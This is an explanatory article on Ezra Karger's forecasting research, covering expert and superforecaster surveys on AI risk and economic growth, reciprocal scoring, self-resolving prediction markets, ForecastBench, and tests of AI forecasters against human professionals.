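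The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of several bad outcomes from AI over that period at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Karger concluded that they disagreed mainly about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

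Timing probably isn't the whole explanation, because the thousand-year question also covered milder outcomes, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, a little over 2% would come before 2100, almost twenty times their forecast of existential catastrophe. Some of the agreement therefore seems to come from the milder outcomes. The two groups also reasoned from different starting points, a difference that a forecasting question cannot easily settle. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

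### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), tracks opinion over time. It began monthly surveys in June 2025 and published its first results that November. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), with Karger as corresponding author, describes a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. For most quantities, people give a middle estimate and a range, so the surveys capture each person's uncertainty as well as the differences between people.

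The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and AI to use 7% of the country's electricity, up from about 1%. The public generally expected slower progress. Economists barely differed from computer scientists or AI company staff. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts about AI's progress over the next few years, although the two groups differed widely on extinction risk in the XPT.

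Individual experts still differed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

One early LEAP result was misreported. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each one in 2030. The paper reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability that the average expert gave it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the error, and a blogger who writes as titotal then explained why the expected share of panelists differs from the probability. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, would answer 26% (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 ×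 10).

FRI corrected the wording within weeks. Karger defended the design because researchers can score the forecasts against the panel's eventual choice, and noted that the paper's main findings did not depend on this question. Both points are fair, but the correction could change only how the answers were described, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, so the 23% is best not used as a measure of what experts believe.

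In its survey of April and May 2026, LEAP repeated one of its first questions. It asked people to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

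The same survey asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

A larger surprise came in November 2026, when an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of seven famous mathematics problems known as the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025, when mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter put it below 30%.

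This does not show that 60% was too low, because events with a 60% chance should happen more often than not, and a single outcome is compatible with any probability above zero. It can still change how much to trust each forecaster. The proof was 2.7 times as likely under a forecast of 81% as under one of 30%, so a reader who had trusted two such experts equally should now put about 73% of that trust in the more optimistic one. A string of other results could reverse this modest change.

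The date is more informative than the outcome. A 60% chance over fifteen years, spread at a constant yearly rate, implies only about a 6% chance in the first year. We can't tell from the 2040 forecast how the panel spread its expectations over time, but anyone who arrived at 60% by imagining slow progress through the 2030s should reconsider that reasoning. Comparing many forecasts with their outcomes would be a better test of the panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record yet on the arrival of human-level AI.

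### The economic effects of AI

LEAP can show that experts disagree, but a forecast of economic growth combines beliefs about what AI will be able to do with beliefs about how those capabilities will affect the economy. To try to separate these beliefs, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants first forecast the American economy as they expected it to develop. They then gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the economy again under each scenario.

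In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks while matching their current cost and reliability. The blog post *Groupthink* praises the survey's transparency but calls the scenarios too optimistic. That criticism affects the probabilities respondents gave the scenarios more than the forecasts that assume a given scenario.

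The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5%, slightly above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term. The economists predicted this despite giving moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance on average. They pointed out that new technologies spread slowly and the population is ageing.

Under rapid AI progress, economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of that fall, or ten million jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth. Each of these large changes has a rough precedent in American history.

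Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to find the source of the disagreement. This method splits the variance of the forecasts into variance between scenarios and variance within them. In an invented example, three economists forecast growth of 2%, 4% and 6% under rapid progress and 1%, 2% and 3% under slow progress, and the two scenarios are equally likely. The six forecasts have a variance of 2.67. The scenario averages, 4% and 2%, have a variance of 1. The remaining 1.67 is the average variance within the scenarios, so 63% of the variance would remain even if everyone knew which scenario was coming.

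In their forecasts, experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from the same AI abilities, and less because they expected different abilities. This fits the XPT, where the two groups expected similar AI progress but had very different expectations about explosive growth. The finding also contradicts the common view that economists would forecast faster growth if they took AI progress seriously.

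However, the result is less reliable for 2050 than it would be for 2030, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who both accept the rapid scenario may still imagine very different AI systems in 2050. The decomposition would count that as disagreement about economic effects, although it is about what AI will be able to do.

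## Scoring methods, experiments and tests of AI forecasters

Forecasting tournaments work because people expect someone to check their answers, but the questions Karger cares about most can be checked only too late or not at all. Nobody can reward a forecaster today for being right about 2100. Policy questions have a similar problem, because if a government closes the schools, nobody will observe how many people would have died with the schools open.

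Asking for one forecast with a policy and one without it doesn't isolate the effect the forecaster expects the policy to have. A forecaster may think that mask mandates save lives and still predict more deaths where a government imposes one, because governments impose mandates when epidemics are bad. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) therefore told people to imagine that a policy started at once, with everything else unchanged. This makes the question clear, but there is still no known answer to score the forecasts against.

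### Reciprocal scoring

Their solution was to score forecasts against other forecasts. The organiser recruits people with strong records and splits them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person earns a larger prize the smaller the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

As an invented example, suppose two teams of five forecast how many millions of people pandemics will kill this century. Team A's forecasts are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 100, with a median of 50, and team B's are 30, 40, 60, 70 and 90, with a median of 60. Each forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between their forecast and the other team's median, so it can be calculated without knowing the true number of deaths. The member of team A who said 60 has a penalty of zero, and those who said 20 and 100 each have a penalty of 40², or 1,600.

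Karger and colleagues use an example to show why forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other might still research a question. Three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number. They can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. Any of these answers is stable once everyone has settled on it, since nobody gains by changing alone. But if two of them know that the third always does the work, and expect the work to lead everyone to the same answer, only 500 million remains stable. The method therefore depends on recruiting people whom the others expect to be conscientious.

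*Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, describes the most accurate answer as the natural meeting point for people who expect each other to aim for accuracy. A famous published estimate is also a natural meeting point and is much easier to find, so forecasters asked about human extinction could converge on the estimate in Toby Ord's table.

A forecaster who thinks the others are wrong also has a reason to hide it. In the paper's model, people care about both telling the truth and winning the prize, so they report a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. These are the same if they think the others are unbiased. But suppose a forecaster believes the answer is 500 million, expects the others to say 300 million and gives the prize three times the weight of the truth. The best report is then (500 + 3 × 300)/4, or 350 million.

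Private information creates the same temptation. The paper's remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of fifty opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure document, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. Friends on opposite teams could also collude, so organisers need to keep team membership anonymous.

In the first test, in June 2021, the researchers asked 1,284 people to predict ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned people to compete for prizes for accuracy, to compete for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (the reciprocal group), or to enter a lottery in which accuracy did not matter. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The accuracy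 group did slightly better than the reciprocal group on a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave.

This is good evidence that people will work as hard to predict a skilled panel's forecasts as to predict actual events. It is weaker evidence for the full method, because the 17 superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, which gave them a direct incentive to be right. Two teams that forecast events in 2100 by predicting each other have no such incentive.

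The second study did have two teams predict each other's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, the teams, each made up of about a dozen proven forecasters, estimated American Covid-19 deaths under eleven policies and two combinations of policies. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement). They expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000 that year.

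The teams agreed with each other, but their forecasts were too low. The median forecast without new policies was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by late September. Anyone who had foreseen the true figures would have lost money by reporting them. Reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that both teams share, and teams that read the same epidemiological models and news will share many errors.

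The forecasters could have ranked the policies correctly even if their totals were wrong. Later research also found that bans on large gatherings did relatively little, but several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked. The forecasters had ranked these orders first among the single policies, though the version they considered was stricter than most American orders. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, usually by a small margin.

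In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed using the same idea to judge which questions are informative, which explanations are insightful and which policies would reduce risk most. The XPT then used it for the distant risks.

### Markets that settle themselves

Reciprocal scoring can pay people well for agreeing on an answer they put little effort into. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that would pay nothing for such agreement.

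Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own probability. After each forecast, there is a small fixed chance that the market ends. The final forecast is then used in place of the true outcome. Most forecasters earn money according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, measured against the final one, while the last few receive a flat fee.

If the previous forecast was *p*, a new forecaster says *q* and the market's final forecast is *r*, the payment is proportional to *r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). Someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% scores 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and −0.17 if it is 40%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast scores zero, so a crowd that repeats one number earns nothing from its forecasts.

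The flat fee guards against manipulation. A forecaster who knew that the next person would be the last could exaggerate, pull that person's forecast in the same direction and profit. But if many people with their own information forecast in between, the effect of the exaggeration fades. The market therefore scores only people who are far enough from the end and pays the rest the flat fee. Because the market ends at random, nobody knows in advance who will be scored.

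Srinivasan and his co-authors proved that honest reporting is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest too. The proof assumes that people are rational, don't mind risk and start from the same beliefs. Everyone must also bring some new information, but nobody can have so much that it settles the question. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that people's information is independent given the outcome. Ordinary prediction markets need the same assumption to guarantee honesty, but their prices are eventually checked against events. If everyone in a self-resolving market has read the same mistaken article, the final forecaster probably has too, and no such check exposes the error. The paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how real people would behave.

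### AI as an assistant

Karger has also tested whether AI can help people forecast, using questions whose answers can be checked. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park, Karger, Sean Trott and Tetlock gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI chatbot they could consult.

One group used a chatbot that followed the habits of good forecasters, such as breaking a problem into parts and looking for errors in its own reasoning. A second group used an equally advanced model, but the researchers had instructed it to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group used a weaker model that gave no predictions. Both advanced chatbots improved accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with the control.

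Oddly, the bad adviser helped about as much as the good one. One question had an unusually large effect on the results, and without it the gains were 41% for the good adviser and 29% for the bad one. But the researchers made that comparison after seeing the data, and with only six questions, a single one can easily change the result. The control used a weaker model that also gave no probabilities, so the study can't separate the value of a better model from the value of being given a number.

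The researchers had also worried that a shared adviser would make people's forecasts more alike and so make their average less accurate. They found no consistent evidence of this, or that the adviser helped weaker forecasters more.

In 2024 it made sense to treat AI as an assistant to human forecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues recount that GPT-4 had failed to do significantly better than uninformed guessing in a real tournament a year earlier. More recent systems forecast well enough alone that it is now also worth asking how much a person adds to them.

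### ForecastBench

A fair test of an AI forecaster needs questions whose answers the AI cannot have seen. Earlier tests used events that happened after a model's stated training cut-off date, but those dates can be wrong, and later training can add newer facts. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking only about events that had not happened yet.

Their software collects questions every night from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket. The other five are datasets, which the software uses with a template to create questions such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Every two weeks it draws 1,000 of the collected questions, and AI developers have 24 hours to answer them. The dataset questions cover dates from a week to ten years ahead.

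A market question may stay open for years, and until it closes, the benchmark scores forecasts against the site's latest crowd forecast. This resembles reciprocal scoring and has a similar weakness, because a system can look accurate by copying the crowd. The leading models in the first round had all received the crowd's forecasts for the market questions.

In that round, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, and the public's had 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with access to the crowd's forecasts, and the best model result without them was 0.136. Models did especially badly when they had to judge two events together, such as a recession and a record stock market. Giving them news articles did not help, perhaps because the 2024 models searched badly. *AIA Forecaster*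 (2025), a technical report on a later AI system, describes good searching as arguably the most important part of forecasting.

These results are now out of date, but the superforecasters' answers are still the human benchmark. New AI systems answer different questions, which may be easier, so FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty.

As a simplified example, suppose some older models averaged 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.12 on a set from 2026. Superforecasters who scored 0.10 in 2024 beat them by 0.05. A new system that scores 0.08 in 2026 beats them by only 0.04, so the superforecasters rank higher despite their worse raw score. The comparison is fair only if the older models were equally good at both sets, but a model trained in 2023 may be worse at the 2026 questions because its training data is more out of date.

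### When will AI lead?

In October 2025 FRI extended the trend in these adjusted scores and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In LEAP survey results published on 23 February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to pass the benchmark's superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

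Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to that word. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a passage from the full report that the blog post left out. Many respondents had thought an AI win would mean little, because the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024 and many questions concern finance, sport or weather, where access to data matters more than judgement. *AIA Forecaster* similarly criticises questions on chess ratings.

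Respondents also pointed out that with so many systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually win by luck. If a slightly worse system had a 2% chance of coming out ahead in each test, fifty independent tests would produce at least one false winner 64% of the time.

The objection is partly right. "Bullish" suggests enthusiasm about AI's judgement, but many respondents were predicting that AI would pass a test they didn't much respect. However, the blog post did say that people debated the milestone's significance, so FRI had not hidden the disagreement. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, although its criticisms of the benchmark come largely from FRI's own report.

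In early 2026, superforecasters still led the overall leaderboard, and Good Judgment described them as almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI system on market questions. It gave the scores as 0.40 and 0.59 but presumably meant 0.040 and 0.059, since answering 50% every time scores 0.25. AI systems have improved since then, so that lead is poor evidence about who leads at the end of the year.

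Metaculus gives its professional forecasters and AI systems the same new questions, so it doesn't have to rely on old human scores. In its tournament from January to April 2026, a team of ten professionals competed against a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. Metaculus found that the professionals led by 1.25 points a question, which was not statistically significant. In four earlier comparisons, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, they had led by 8.9 to 20 points.

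The points are based on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. If the bots gave the true outcome 60%, a 20-point lead is like giving it 73%, and a 1.25-point lead is like giving it 60.8%. The bots therefore appear to have closed most of the gap in a year, though 99 questions are limited evidence. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

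The strongest bot in that tournament, GreeneiBot2, also placed ninth of 2,975 entrants in the 2025 Astral Codex Ten contest, according to *Open Thread 419*. Karger had won the previous year's contest. Two good results against different competitors make luck a less likely explanation for the bot's success, as they did for Karger's.

### Numbers and reasons

A more accurate forecast is useful only if someone acts on it, and critics say that decision-makers rarely do. Karger partly agrees. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, he said that weather forecasts clearly save lives, but that he saw less evidence so far that group probability forecasts about world affairs are useful. The tournaments that made superforecasters famous measured accuracy but not the quality of explanations, and an official can't easily defend a decision by citing a "black box number" from strangers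 on the internet.

If this is right, making forecasts even more accurate won't be enough. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to pay people for their reasons as well as their forecasts.

They began by explaining why reasons improve a forecast. Suppose an event looks 50% likely, and two analysts each study it and say 80%. If they used separate evidence, each has multiplied the odds by four, and together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If they read the same report, the right answer is still 80%. Both analysts say 80% in either case, so a listener needs their explanations to tell which case it is.

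The loss from overlapping evidence can be large. In the paper's model, if any two experts share a quarter of their information, ten experts' forecasts without explanations are worth about as much as those of three independent experts, and adding more experts could never raise that above four. With explanations, the ten are worth at least 3.8 independent experts, and more if later experts keep bringing new information.

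The proposed scheme adds a supervisor, who reads the experts' reports in turn and updates a forecast after each. The supervisor earns money for accuracy, and each expert for improving the supervisor's forecast. Writing an explanation takes effort, and no expert would bother if the supervisor trusted the experts and would accept their numbers without one. The supervisor must therefore commit in advance to ignoring any forecast that comes without an explanation. If the payments cover the effort, each expert is then better off explaining, provided the others explain honestly.

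The paper acknowledges that an expert could invent a false explanation that supports the same number and earn just as much. To address this, it suggests paying experts partly for the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, which suffer when an explanation misleads the people who come next. For questions without a known answer, the paper sketches a version that ends at random, like the self-resolving market. It also suggests that AI could serve as the supervisor.

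Srinivasan and colleagues had not yet tested any of this on people. Keeping the commitment may be the hardest part in practice, because an official in an emergency would have to ignore a good forecast from a trusted expert who had no time to write an explanation. The scheme also pays for explanations that help other forecasters avoid counting the same evidence twice. Karger's officials need reasons they can use to defend a decision, and an explanation that prevents double counting could be poorly suited to that.
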